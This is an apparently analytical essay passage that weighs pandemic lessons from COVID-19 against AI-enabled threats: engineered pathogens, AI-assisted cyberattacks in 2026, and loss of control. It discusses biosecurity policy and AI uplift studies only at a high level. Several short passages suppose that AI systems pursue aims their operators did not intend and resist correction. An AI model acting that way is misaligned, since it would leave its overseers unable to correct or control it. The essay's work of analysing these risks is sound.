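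The policy also shut out some New Zealanders because quarantine had too few rooms. In 2022 the High Court ruled that the system for allocating rooms had unjustifiably limited citizens' right to come home. The Delta variant reached Auckland in August 2021, and a lockdown of about 15 weeks failed to eliminate it.

The second report of the NZ Royal Commission COVID-19 Lessons Learned, *Whītiki Aotearoa* (2026), concludes that elimination saved many lives but stopped being feasible, and that the government did not adapt early enough to later variants. According to RNZ's *Covid-19 response inquiry finds government's response effective but late, poorly communicated* (2026), officials should have started work on a replacement strategy much earlier in 2021, and Auckland's lockdown went on longer than necessary. The commissioners want any future government to present elimination as temporary from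 the start. Chris Hipkins, then minister for the COVID-19 response, told RNZ that ministers had used the best evidence available at the time.

China fared much worse when it ended its elimination policy. It kept the policy until December 2022, when many of its oldest people still lacked a booster, and then dropped it almost overnight. Hong Xiao and colleagues estimated about 1.9 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in the next two months, though with a very wide range. The comparison by Boyd and colleagues stops at the end of 2021, so it leaves out these deaths.

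### Sweden without a lockdown

Sweden never ordered people to stay at home. It kept schools open for most children under 16, but banned gatherings of more than 50 people, moved older pupils' lessons online and asked people to work from home if they could. By the end of 2020 its COVID-19 death rate was about ten times Norway's, and nearly half of the dead had lived in care homes. But several counts of excess deaths from 2020 to 2022 put Sweden among the lowest in Europe. Excess deaths in neighbouring countries rose in 2022, after they had reopened, and some of the Swedes who died in 2020 were so frail that they would probably have died within a year or two.

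A country whose people follow advice can evidently avoid a lockdown without a lasting catastrophe, as Sweden did. But Swedes changed their behaviour, and many of them live alone, so their experience is a poor guide to what would happen in a crowded city where people ignore the advice. Advice was also not enough in the first wave. Sweden's official commission concluded in 2022 that relying mainly on voluntary measures had been broadly right, but that the government should have taken stricter measures in February and March 2020.

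### What the response cost

School closures did some of the most lasting damage. Bastian Betthäuser and colleagues combined 42 studies from 15 mostly rich countries and found that pupils had lost about 35% of a normal year's learning. Children from poorer families lost more, and pupils had not caught up by 2022. Anna Eva Hallin and colleagues found no loss in reading among Swedish primary pupils, whose schools had stayed open. But Swedish 15-year-olds' scores in an international mathematics test fell by about 20 points between 2018 and 2022, a larger fall than the average for rich countries. Closures therefore cannot explain every decline.

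The International Monetary Fund, cited by Boyd and colleagues, estimated the lost output from 2020 through 2024 at $13.8 trillion, nearly 3% of what the world produced in those years. Restrictions caused only part of this loss, since fear would have kept customers away from many businesses anyway. School closures, by contrast, were mostly official decisions.

It is unclear whether elimination cost more than other strategies. Boyd and colleagues found no consistent link between border closures and economic growth, although among the richest third of countries, those with the longest closures grew more slowly. König and Winkler found in *The impact of government responses to the COVID-19 pandemic on GDP growth* (2021) that restrictions did less harm to growth in countries that pursued elimination, but this result depended on which of the 44 countries they counted as pursuing it.

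Public debt rose from about 84% of world output in 2019 to about 99% in 2020, according to the IMF. The fall in output caused a small part of the rise. Most of the rest came from support for households and firms and from lower tax receipts. Some of the spending had little to do with the virus. New Zealand's NZ$60 billion recovery fund equalled nearly a fifth of the country's annual output. In the New Zealand Government's *Government responds to COVID-19 Inquiry* (2026), the health minister, whose party was in opposition during the pandemic, cites the commission's finding that more than half of the fund went on programmes not directly related to the virus.

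Disrupted health care killed people too, but nobody has a reliable count. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, subtracted reported COVID-19 deaths from excess deaths in 59 countries. The remainder was almost zero in advanced economies, but in emerging economies it was about 10% of normal mortality in 2020 and 2021. The researchers attribute this largely to disrupted care, but some of these deaths must have been from undiagnosed COVID-19.

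### The index that ranked the United States first

In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on how well prepared they were for an epidemic. Researchers used public documents to assess things such as laboratories, emergency plans, hospitals and government effectiveness. The United States ranked first, with 83.5 points out of 100, Britain ranked second and New Zealand 35th.

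Early studies found that preparedness scores predicted countries' outcomes poorly. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found no correlation between the scores and how quickly countries detected the virus or how many people died. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* reached a similar conclusion about the mostly rich members of the OECD.

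Both studies came out in 2020, and the pattern later changed. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked at Britain and the major countries of the European Union. At first, countries with higher scores had higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no link, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores had lower death rates (a correlation of −0.55).

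*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) corrected for two other distortions. Well-prepared countries tend to count their dead more completely, and they have more old people. The paper divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if each age group had died at the American rate. A country with 500 excess deaths, where American rates would have produced 1,000, has a ratio of 0.5. On this measure, across 183 countries, those with higher index scores tended to have lower ratios (a correlation of −0.39), and the link held after adjustment for income.

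But the link disappeared when the team used excess-death estimates from WHO or *The Economist*. Ledesma and colleagues prefer their main source because the others rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths. Where records are poor, however, modellers predict deaths from facts about a country that may also affect its index score, which could create part of the link. Several members of the team also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index. Jang and colleagues used only countries with complete monthly death records. They also found fewer deaths in 2020 and 2021 where scores were higher, but the link weakened when they looked at advanced and emerging economies separately. The index may mainly distinguish rich, well-governed countries from the rest.

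The United States did poorly even after these adjustments. Of the 57 high-income countries in the study by Ledesma and colleagues, 40 had lower age-adjusted death rates than the United States. Ledesma and colleagues blame conflicting state policies, early limits on testing and mixed messages. Someone scoring a country from documents can see that it has excellent laboratories but can't tell whether regulators will let those laboratories test.

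Most of the variation between countries remains unexplained. Even in the more favourable analysis, the index accounts for only about 15% of the variation in death rates (the square of the correlation between them). Its best single category, which covers government effectiveness and social conditions, accounts for about 35%. Boyd and colleagues found that income and the length of border closures together explained 58% of the variation among 36 islands, but the length of closures alone explained less than 2% among other countries. Bollyky and colleagues found trust important but also left most of the variation in infections unexplained.

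Some of the remaining difference between countries comes from errors in the death estimates, and some comes from luck. The virus had been spreading in northern Italy for weeks before doctors there found the first local case, whereas New Zealanders saw Italy's hospitals fill up before anyone in their own country had died.

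## How far an AI-enabled threat resembles the pandemic

New Zealand acted on the warning from Italy, but most Western governments had at least a month's warning from China and did little with it. Victoria Krakovna thought this was a bad sign for AI. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, she considers a gradual arrival of advanced AI, or "slow takeoff", which the researcher Paul Christiano defines as the world economy doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be very fast by past standards. Many people still find the idea reassuring because societies could learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that they had a problem.

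Krakovna argues that the pandemic offered the same advantages and most institutions wasted them. They had experience of SARS but did not apply it well to a virus that people without symptoms could spread. They could have bought masks and built testing capacity cheaply in February 2020. Some people were still calling the virus "just like the flu" in March, so anyone who wanted to act earlier risked looking hysterical. She expects the same with AI and concludes that, without better institutions, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one.

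### Objections and answers

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett replied that the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff. He argued that in early 2020 only careful analysis of data could show that the virus was worse than influenza. In a slow takeoff, he said, AI would be doing much of the world's work before it became dangerous, and nobody could overlook it. Krakovna partly agreed. She thought the response during 2020 was most relevant to a takeoff lasting months, and that a slow takeoff was better compared to how prepared countries were before the pandemic, after years of smaller epidemics and expert warnings. But she doubted that familiarity with AI would alarm people, because someone whose household robot had never tried to take over the world might find the worry sillier than before.

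Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought institutions would have more time to respond to AI. They took about two months to act on the virus, which was too slow for an epidemic but would be fast enough for a problem that develops over years. He conceded that they might not hurry without an obvious crisis. He also expected AI to bring fewer surprises, because the causes of dangerous behaviour would stay much the same as systems became more powerful. He gave up part of this argument when another commenter pointed out that governments had failed at familiar tasks too. Finally, he argued that developers can try to avoid ever deploying a dangerous system, whereas nobody can completely prevent new viruses from appearing. Krakovna answered that societies can also make outbreaks less likely, for instance with safer laboratories.

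If Shah is right that the important work comes before the danger, the relevant evidence is how ready countries were before 2020, and that evidence is mixed. South Korea prepared for fast testing after its small MERS outbreak, but other rich countries did not copy it. Institutions can evidently learn from a small disaster, but perhaps mostly from one they suffered themselves.

In a later comment, Krakovna noted that Britain was slow again to respond to the Alpha variant, when ministers did not want to "cancel Christmas". But she thought governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus. This gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least when a new warning resembles an old one, and that minor AI disasters might prepare them for worse ones. The response to Omicron is only modest support for this, because some of the fastest measures were travel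 bans that began after the variant had arrived, and governments already had the tests and vaccines they had lacked in January 2020.

### Three threats compared

AI-enabled threats vary widely. They include released pathogens, automated cyberattacks, and the possibility that people lose control of AI systems, which would then pursue aims their operators did not intend and could not correct.

| | COVID-19 | Released pathogen | Automated cyberattacks | Loss of control |
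|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning time | Weeks | Perhaps none before people fall ill | Months, from tests of leading models | Disputed |
| Speed of growth | Doubled every 3 to 4 days at first | Similar or faster | Minutes to hours | Unknown |
| Opponent who adapts on purpose | No, only evolution | Yes, in planning the attack | Yes, continually | Possibly the AI system itself |
| Several attacks at once | No | Possible | Normal | Possible, as copies of a model share its faults |
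| Recovery | Years, with millions dead | Perhaps slower and costlier | Usually possible, from backups | Perhaps impossible |
| Defenders gain from the same technology | Yes | Yes, in design more than delivery | Yes, but attackers may gain first | Uncertain |

Nobody has yet deliberately started a pandemic or lost control of an AI system on a large scale, so the entries for those threats are based on argument.

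*Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022) gives the fullest argument about deliberate pandemics. Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worries most about several outbreaks starting at once in different cities. If infections double every *T* days, starting with *n* times as many gives an epidemic a head start of *T* × log₂ *n* days. With ten starting points and a four-day doubling time, that is about 13 days, which is less than many governments lost through hesitation in 2020. The effect on containment would be greater. If health officials have an 80% chance of stopping any one outbreak, their chance of stopping ten separate ones is about 11% (0.8^10). Ten outbreaks of different diseases would be worse still, because each would need its own tests and vaccine from the same laboratories and factories.

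Esvelt accepts that scientists can design a vaccine within a day of reading a pathogen's genome, but argues that testing, manufacturing and distribution take too long. He writes that Omicron infected a quarter of the United States and as much as half of Europe within 100 days of first being sequenced. A vaccine that met the G7's 100-day target would have come too late for those people. A capable attacker might also choose a pathogen that existing vaccines and drugs do not cover.

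He therefore favours barriers that work against any respiratory disease. He would stockpile comfortable powered respirators for the people who keep food, water, electricity, policing and health care going, about 10% of Americans. He would also install lamps that kill airborne microbes with short-wavelength ultraviolet light, which appears to be harmless to skin and eyes. When he wrote, nobody had tested how much these lamps reduce infection among people who share a building, and they cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year for every 100 square metres. The respirators are the safer investment. A country could have both ready before anyone identifies the disease.

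Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe the biological threat as a cross between the nuclear and cyber threats. Many people can get the tools, as they can for cyberattacks, and there is no equivalent of enriched uranium for governments to control. One event could also kill millions, as with nuclear weapons. COVID-19 happened to be mistaken for influenza in American emergency rooms, but an attacker might try to conceal an outbreak.

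Another difference is that cybercrime is profitable, so it supports many attackers, whereas spreading disease brings no comparable profit. Few people have had both the skill and the wish to spread disease, and governments have had to consider that a contagious weapon might infect their own citizens. Companies buy protection against hackers because they would bear much of the loss themselves, but no company has the same reason to pay for defences against a pandemic, since most of the harm falls on the public. We should therefore expect constant cyberattacks and very rare biological attacks, with much weaker private defences against the biological ones.

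In cybersecurity, better tools for attackers have often ended up helping defenders. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, give the example of programs that automatically search software for flaws. These programs have long outperformed unaided humans, and anyone can download them. Defenders had the same programs as attackers and better access to their own systems, so the programs became a standard defense. They admit that the internet's early years were rough, with 15-year-olds able to bring down leading shopping sites.

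According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), one of the technology chiefs at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable. The agency also warns in *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that a defender's program could make a mistake that shuts down the hospital it is supposed to protect, while an attacker's program can try again after a mistake.

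We can learn least from the pandemic about loss of control. Toner excludes it from her case for adaptation because people have long experience with the misuse of new tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. Adaptation works by noticing harm, trying a remedy and trying again if it fails. If a system resisted correction, people might not get a second attempt. Shah hopes the same faults will appear first in weaker systems, where people can still fix them. If they do not, a society that waits to adapt will have no earlier failures to learn from.

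### The adaptation buffer

Toner argues for adaptation because the cost of reproducing an AI ability falls quickly once a model has it, even though building the best model gets more expensive every year. Limits on advanced chips may therefore restrict who can build the leading models, but they cannot keep a dangerous ability rare for long. During the adaptation buffer, the period when the ability is still rare, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

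She suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can keep new abilities private for a while, and researchers can forecast dangerous abilities so that preparation starts before any model has them. She acknowledges that this may not be enough. Several threats might arrive together, or somebody might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

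Toner wrote that a task requiring a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming laptop a couple of years later. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that the gap between leading and publicly available abilities is "at most a few months, not years". The table represents "a few months" as 120 days and compares this with how long some pandemic responses took.

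| Response | Time taken | Compared with a 120-day buffer |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea: request for a test to about 50 laboratories using it | 11 days | 0.1 times |
| Britain: recruiting team set up to first aprons from new makers | 25 days | 0.2 times |
| Omicron named to US authorisation of an updated booster | 278 days | 2.3 times |
| Virus genome to vaccination of half of US adults | 500 days | 4.2 times |
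| Virus genome to two doses for 45.5% of the world | 697 days | 5.8 times |

Simple products can be ready well within the buffer, but vaccines take far longer. Hesitation would also use up some of the buffer. Britain locked down 53 days after the WHO declared an emergency, nearly half of a 120-day buffer.

Forecasting could make up much of the difference. Suppose a defence takes *D* days to put in place, the dangerous ability becomes widely available *L* days after it first appears, and a forecast gives *F* days' notice before that. If people start work at once, society is exposed for

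*D* − *L* − *F* days.

If a defence takes 500 days and the buffer is 120 days, the exposure lasts 380 days without a forecast and 15 days with a forecast a year ahead. Each day of earlier notice shortens the exposure as much as a day's delay in the ability's spread, and it does not require anyone to restrict AI. But earlier notice won't help if governments treat it as they treated the warnings about coronaviruses before 2020.

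The comparison also makes biological defence look better than it is, because the vaccine times are measured from when scientists already have the virus's genome. During an adaptation buffer, governments can stockpile respirators, extend wastewater monitoring and build factories, but they cannot make the vaccine because nobody knows which pathogen an attacker might use. Work on the vaccine would start only after an attack, and how long it took would depend on how well governments had prepared.

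The buffer is much more useful against cyberattacks than against pandemics. A company with early access to a leading model can use it to find and repair the actual flaws in its own programs before attackers have anything similar.

### What AI could speed up

AI could most obviously help design a vaccine, but design took only two of Moderna's 500 days. Suppose AI made design instant, removed the 32 days of further data collection and review, and halved the 63 days spent on the first batch and laboratory checks. Half of American adults would then have been vaccinated after about 434 days instead of 500, a saving of 13%. That estimate is generous, because regulators spent part of the 32 days waiting for safety data.

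Most of the remaining time went on trials, manufacturing and delivery, and more intelligence would not obviously shorten these steps. A volunteer's immune system needs weeks to respond to a dose. AI may help to run factories better, but new ones would still take time to build. People also have to agree to be vaccinated.

AI could save far more time by improving what is ready before an outbreak. If AI helped researchers find more existing drugs that worked, as dexamethasone did, patients would not have to wait for new factories. The biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange told the podcast host Wiblin (2026) that several vaccines against whole families of viruses were already in mid- and late-stage human trials. A government could give such a vaccine to soldiers and essential workers in advance. That would remove most of the response time if the vaccine worked against the pathogen that appeared.

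Unlike vaccines, software patches need no human trials or factories, and a company can send one to every connected computer within hours. The slow step is getting organisations to install it. A hospital may put off an update because it cannot risk an interruption, or because the manufacturer no longer supports an old scanner.

### AI and biology by 2026

Researchers measure how much AI helps would-be attackers by comparing people who have access to a model with similar people who have only the internet. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues review the main studies. In 2024 the research organisation RAND asked teams to plan hypothetical biological attacks and found no significant difference between the plans made with a language model and those made without. A 2025 laboratory study with only ten participants found signs that AI had improved their skills. In a study from February 2026, novices with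 language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. They were answering questions and doing exercises on a computer, so the result does not show that novices could do the same work in a laboratory.

Developers' assessments have also changed. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons. It thought they fell short of a higher threshold for entirely new weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

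Moulange told Wiblin in January 2026 that most studies had found AI gave complete beginners little meaningful help, and that the evidence was stronger for people with some training. He compared this with programming, where AI tools help an experienced engineer more than a novice. People in between gain the most, because beginners fail even with good advice and top experts hardly need it. The February study weakens his point about beginners, at least for work on a computer.

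For years, experts were reassured by how much practical skill laboratory work requires. On a test published in 2025 that asked why experiments had gone wrong, virologists answered 22% of the questions in their own fields correctly, and the best AI model scored about 45%. By April 2026, a newer model had outperformed every expert who took the test. A written test cannot measure hands-on skill, which Sherwood-Randall and colleagues still regard as a significant but shrinking barrier.

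The same abilities can help defenders. In an exercise on beneficial research, pairs of general biologists using Anthropic's new models designed laboratory procedures that expert graders rated as comparable to specialists' work or better. One task took them about 16 hours, and the graders thought it might have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Such help could also be useful to a team developing a vaccine, though the team would still have to run trials.

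Moulange put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic at 1% to 2% in 2026, in line with a survey of experts, and expected it to rise. Even if it stayed constant, the chance over ten years would be 10% to 18%. Such estimates are little more than informed guesses, because there has never been such a pandemic to check them against.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Cyberattacks are a better test because AI-assisted ones are already common. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks and defence within months. According to Martin, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks on 24 November, dating the rise from September. Attackers were combining cheap open models, or illicitly resold access to other models, with software that security teams had written to test their own defences.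 The most common of these programs was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October. The warning came about three months before the rise, close to the buffer that Kapoor and Narayanan describe.

Even a specialist agency did not recognise the trend at once. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that on 3 November officials could see a surge in newly discovered flaws but no matching rise in attackers' use of them. The two statements are about slightly different things, but they suggest the rise had been under way for weeks before the agency could confirm it.

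None of the weaknesses that attackers exploited was new, and the NCSC said that good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Organisations had long known how to protect themselves but had not done so, much like governments in February 2020. This supports Krakovna's view of how institutions treat warnings. But the agency can count only the attacks that somebody notices, and it said that the current programs were easy to detect but future ones might not be.

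Defenders are also using AI. Large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of Linux, which runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in one month. These fixes protect only the organisations that install them. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses in place and warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

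On 1 December the NCSC published another warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, a practice network with no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC advised organisations to connect less of their equipment to the internet and to install security fixes within hours. If publicly available models catch up in about four months, organisations have until spring 2027 to follow that advice.

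## Does the record favour prevention or resilience?

The NCSC's advice takes it for granted that attackers will soon have the new capability, and asks organisations to be ready. A critic of this approach can argue from the pandemic as follows:

1. A new, fast-growing threat does most of its harm before adaptation arrives.
2. COVID-19 shows this, even though experts had foreseen such a threat for years.
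3. Some AI-enabled threats could be worse than COVID-19.
4. So prevention must come first.

### How well the argument holds

Most of the harm from COVID-19 came before societies had adapted through vaccination. WHO's estimates imply that about two-thirds of the excess deaths up to the end of 2023 had happened by the end of 2021, when roughly half of the world's population had received two doses. People changed their behaviour much sooner, within weeks, and American deaths before vaccination stayed far below Imperial College London's worst case.

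The timing of the harm is also weaker evidence against relying on adaptation than it seems. If a countermeasure worked perfectly from its first day, all of the harm would come before it. Most of the damage in a house fire happens before the firefighters arrive, but nobody thinks this makes them unnecessary. A better objection to relying on adaptation is that 22.1 million people died.

Experts had foreseen a coronavirus pandemic, but most governments made little use of the warning. South Korea did learn from MERS, so the failure was not inevitable.

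Few people on either side deny that something worse than COVID-19 is possible. Feldman and Feldman (2025), in *The U.S. Cannot Prevent Every AI Biothreat—But It Can Outpace Them*, favour resilience, yet they accept that AI currently helps attackers more than defenders in biology. Their example is protein language models, which learn from known proteins and propose new ones. A drug made this way has to bind to its target, be safe for patients and be possible to manufacture in bulk, and most candidates fail on at least one count, while a weapon has fewer requirements. They propose designing a countermeasure within days and manufacturing it within weeks. Vaccinating half of American adults against COVID-19 took 500 days.

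Even if all this is right, the conclusion also depends on prevention working at a price worth paying. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance of an attack that would kill 10 million people, an average of 200,000 deaths a year. Halving either the chance or the harm would save an average of 100,000 lives a year. Doing both would save 150,000, so the second measure adds only half as much as the first. On these numbers, a government should start with whichever is cheaper, however bad the threat is. The critic's argument is much stronger where adaptation could not reduce the harm at all, as might happen if people permanently lost control of an AI system.

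### Was resilience ever tried?

Defenders of resilience can reply that the pandemic cannot show that preparation fails, because the societies it struck had hardly prepared. *AI Could Break Things; Let's Use It As a Wakeup Call*, a blog essay, argues that governments spent trillions coping with COVID-19 but still neglect much cheaper measures such as better ventilation, wastewater monitoring and standby factories. The results were good where governments did prepare or pay in advance, as with South Korea's tests and Operation Warp Speed.

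We should expect governments to underfund preparations for pandemics. If a pandemic on this scale comes about once in 50 years, a government with a four-year term has roughly an 8% chance of facing one. More than nine in ten governments that pay for preparations will leave office without seeing any benefit from them. Funding tends to rise after a disaster and then fall. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (September 2026) urged President Trump to restore biodefence capacity at the White House.

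In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments' record on resilience is "underwhelming". They blame the number of people who have to act. Congress has to pass laws and find money, agencies have to cooperate, and hospitals, schools and power companies have to improve their own defences. A president can restrict AI companies with much less help. They also think that decades of accumulated procedure have made the US government bad at ordinary policymaking, and conclude that the government should get better at it.

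This is candid, but it weakens their case. They reject nonproliferation partly because it would require an unrealistic amount of coordination, but their alternative also requires coordination, and from a wider group.

The pandemic also blurs Kapoor and Narayanan's distinction between resilience and "extraordinary" government intervention. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Lockdowns fit at least the last two descriptions, since they confined millions of people who had infected nobody, often under emergency powers that some American states have since limited. A society that neglects resilience may therefore end up with extraordinary measures. Kapoor and Narayanan say something similar about AI, that governments can invest in resilience now or be forced into harsher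 and less effective action later.

Prevention is also short of money, so none of this helps the case for it. *The Crisis That Didn't Happen* (Fletcher, 2026) describes the funding of One Health, an approach that treats the health of people, animals and the environment together, partly to stop diseases from crossing into humans. In February 2026 the Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, awarded $499.6 million to 20 projects, half of them connected with One Health. The total is about $1 for every $28,000 of output the world lost to the pandemic.

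Measures that bring benefits every year are most likely to keep their funding. Cleaner indoor air would reduce ordinary influenza as well as a future pandemic, so voters would benefit even if no attack ever came. A stockpile of masks has no everyday use.

### Stronger than predicted

Another reply is that society adapted better than most alarmed observers expected. *Always Account for Adaptation*, a blog essay, describes its writer buying beans in a Helsinki supermarket in early March 2020, wearing a mask among unworried shoppers and assuming that society would never react in time. A week later the bean shelf was empty. The essay argues more generally that people stop relying on things that have become dangerous, so much of the damage from a new threat is the cost and inconvenience of avoiding it.

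The blogger expects society to cope with AI-assisted cyberattacks for the same reason. Most organisations have poor security but suffer little from it, because skilled attackers are scarce. If attacks became common, these organisations could improve their security a lot at modest cost. The attacks of autumn 2026 partly support this view, since the remedies were already known, but most victims had not applied them in time.

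The essay makes an exception for capabilities that are secret, concentrated in few hands and sudden. People cannot avoid a danger they have not heard of. If only one group has a tool, nobody else can use it for defence, and if it arrives overnight, there is no time to learn. These conditions tend to occur together, so all three are more likely to be met than if they were independent. The blogger is thinking mainly of persuasion and hacking, and thinks such a situation would be hard to sustain. However, a deliberately released pathogen could easily meet all three conditions until the first patients fell ill.

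### A virus ten times as deadly

Critics can also reply that the toll was bearable partly because the virus killed few of those it infected, well under one in 50 in most countries. Suppose 20% of a country's 10 million people catch a virus in the year before most of them can get a vaccine. If it kills 0.7% of those infected, 14,000 people die. If it were ten times as deadly and nothing else changed, including the speed of the response, 140,000 would die.

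But people would behave differently if the virus were deadlier. In the United States, customers avoided businesses more where more people had died locally. Suppose that people become careful once daily deaths reach a certain level, and then hold deaths at that level. With the deadlier virus, deaths reach that level when a tenth as many people are infected, which is about 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10) sooner. If infections double every three to four days, people react 10 to 13 days earlier.

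After that they need only slightly more caution than before. To hold infections steady they have to keep the reproduction number near 1, which takes about the same effort whether 1,000 or 10,000 people are catching the virus each day. The deadlier virus requires the extra caution because fewer people have recovered and become immune. Over the year, 200,000 people catch it instead of 2 million, and deaths are back at 14,000.

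| Virus | Behaviour | Deaths in the year |
|---|---|---|
| Kills 0.7% | As in 2020 | 14,000 |
| Kills 7% | As in 2020 | 140,000 |
| Kills 7% | Infections fall to a tenth, except among people who cannot protect themselves | 49,000 |
| Kills 7% | Infections fall to a tenth for everyone | 14,000 |

The third row assumes the people who cannot protect themselves account for 28% of deaths in the first row, the share of England's deaths that occurred in care homes. If they catch the virus as often as before, 39,200 of them die, along with 10,080 others. This probably overstates deaths in care homes, since more careful staff would bring in less of the virus.

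The table's figures for everyone else are probably too optimistic. A nurse or lorry driver who accepted the risk from COVID-19 might refuse one ten times as large. If enough of them stayed at home, people would die for lack of food, power or medical care. The table leaves out those deaths, as well as the harm from a year of caution with no end in sight until the vaccine arrives. The blogger's reply therefore works for office workers but poorly for the essential workers who supply them, which is a good reason to buy respirators for essential workers beforehand.

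Societies can contain a disease even when it has a high fatality rate. SARS killed about a tenth of its known patients, but health authorities ended the epidemic within months without a vaccine, largely because patients spread it mainly after they were visibly ill. A disease as deadly as SARS that also spread through people without symptoms, as COVID-19 did, would be far more dangerous.

### Prevention's own record

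Before COVID-19, there were as many warnings about the need for prevention as about the need for resilience. Scientists had linked SARS to live animals in Chinese markets, and traders in Wuhan were still selling live wild mammals in late 2019. SARS had also escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, so there was a precedent whether the new virus reached people through the animal trade or a laboratory.

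Nobody has established whether the virus came from a laboratory or from the wildlife trade. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) states as fact that it came from a laboratory, while many virologists think animals at the Wuhan market are the more likely source. According to Carlson's *Animal spillover?* (2026), the argument revived in July 2026 with the release of the pandemic diaries of Anthony Fauci, the former head of the US infectious disease institute. Governments can still tighten the rules on both laboratory safety and the wildlife trade, but they cannot tell which change would have prevented the last pandemic.

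American rules on risky research have kept changing since. Until 2024, three policies covered federally funded work that might make a pathogen more dangerous. The White House merged them that year, but in May 2025, before the merged policy had fully taken effect, President Trump ordered another policy. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues note that officials missed the order's 120-day deadline. The government published the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on 20 July 2026.

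The policy forbids federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The ban covers experiments that make a biological agent more harmful in one of seven ways, such as spreading more easily or resisting a vaccine, and that could have serious consequences for society. An independent body reviews borderline proposals before they can receive funding. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH's director calls this the first explicit prohibition of its kind.

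It has large gaps. Stopping privately funded work would take a new law, and research done entirely on computers, including the design of new biological agents, remains legal unless it involves a foreign country or institution on the government's list of concerns. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to publish the detailed guidance. NIH (2026) is also rewriting its general laboratory safety rules, which date back nearly 50 years, and took comments on a draft until October.

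A ban like this may weaken resilience. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology, which expects the policy to hamper the response to future outbreaks. The policy exempts essential vaccines and drugs, but researchers who want to find out which mutations would defeat a vaccine may have trouble telling whether their work is exempt. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who support tighter regulation find the wording vague.

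Screening DNA orders is a more promising barrier because it inconveniences few legitimate researchers. The White House published a new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. Suppliers will have to verify their customers and check every order of 50 or more genetic letters against sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins. Laboratory machines that print DNA will have to refuse unauthorised jobs. The rules take full effect only in October 2027 and bind only buyers with federal research money, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* They would probably not cover someone planning an attack, who is unlikely to apply for a federal grant. Members of both parties back bills that would extend screening to everyone.

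Feldman and Feldman point out that screening could also miss a harmful protein nobody has seen before, because it compares orders with known pathogens. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want suppliers to judge sequences by what they would do in the body, but Feldman and Feldman doubt that anyone can yet predict this reliably without laboratory tests.

Prevention suffers from the same delays and half-measures that critics criticize in resilience efforts. Its practical advantage is that regulating a few dozen DNA suppliers requires cooperation from far fewer people than a lockdown or vaccination campaign.

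### Delay at the border

Experience with keeping COVID-19 out at the border suggests that prevention and resilience can work together. New Zealand's quarantine saved lives because the country used the delay to vaccinate its adults. Hong Kong's border controls also gained it two years, but it left most of its oldest residents unvaccinated and suffered badly when Omicron arrived.

Two features of New Zealand's elimination strategy may not carry over to AI. The country was surrounded by ocean, and Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no comparable physical barrier. New Zealand also relied on vaccines that companies had tested in countries where the virus was spreading. Delaying a dangerous AI capability helps only if someone with early access to it is building a defence.

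### What to do first

Toner would start defensive work as soon as tests suggest a dangerous capability is near. Her examples include training the operators of power and water systems, stockpiling protective equipment and screening DNA orders. She accepts delaying public release for a limited time, but not trying to keep a capability scarce forever. To show where that would lead, she imagines nuclear bombs needing less uranium each year, until inspectors have to watch anyone who owns a large plot of soil. She has found that many supporters of nonproliferation, if pressed, want only a year or two of delay, which is close to her own view.

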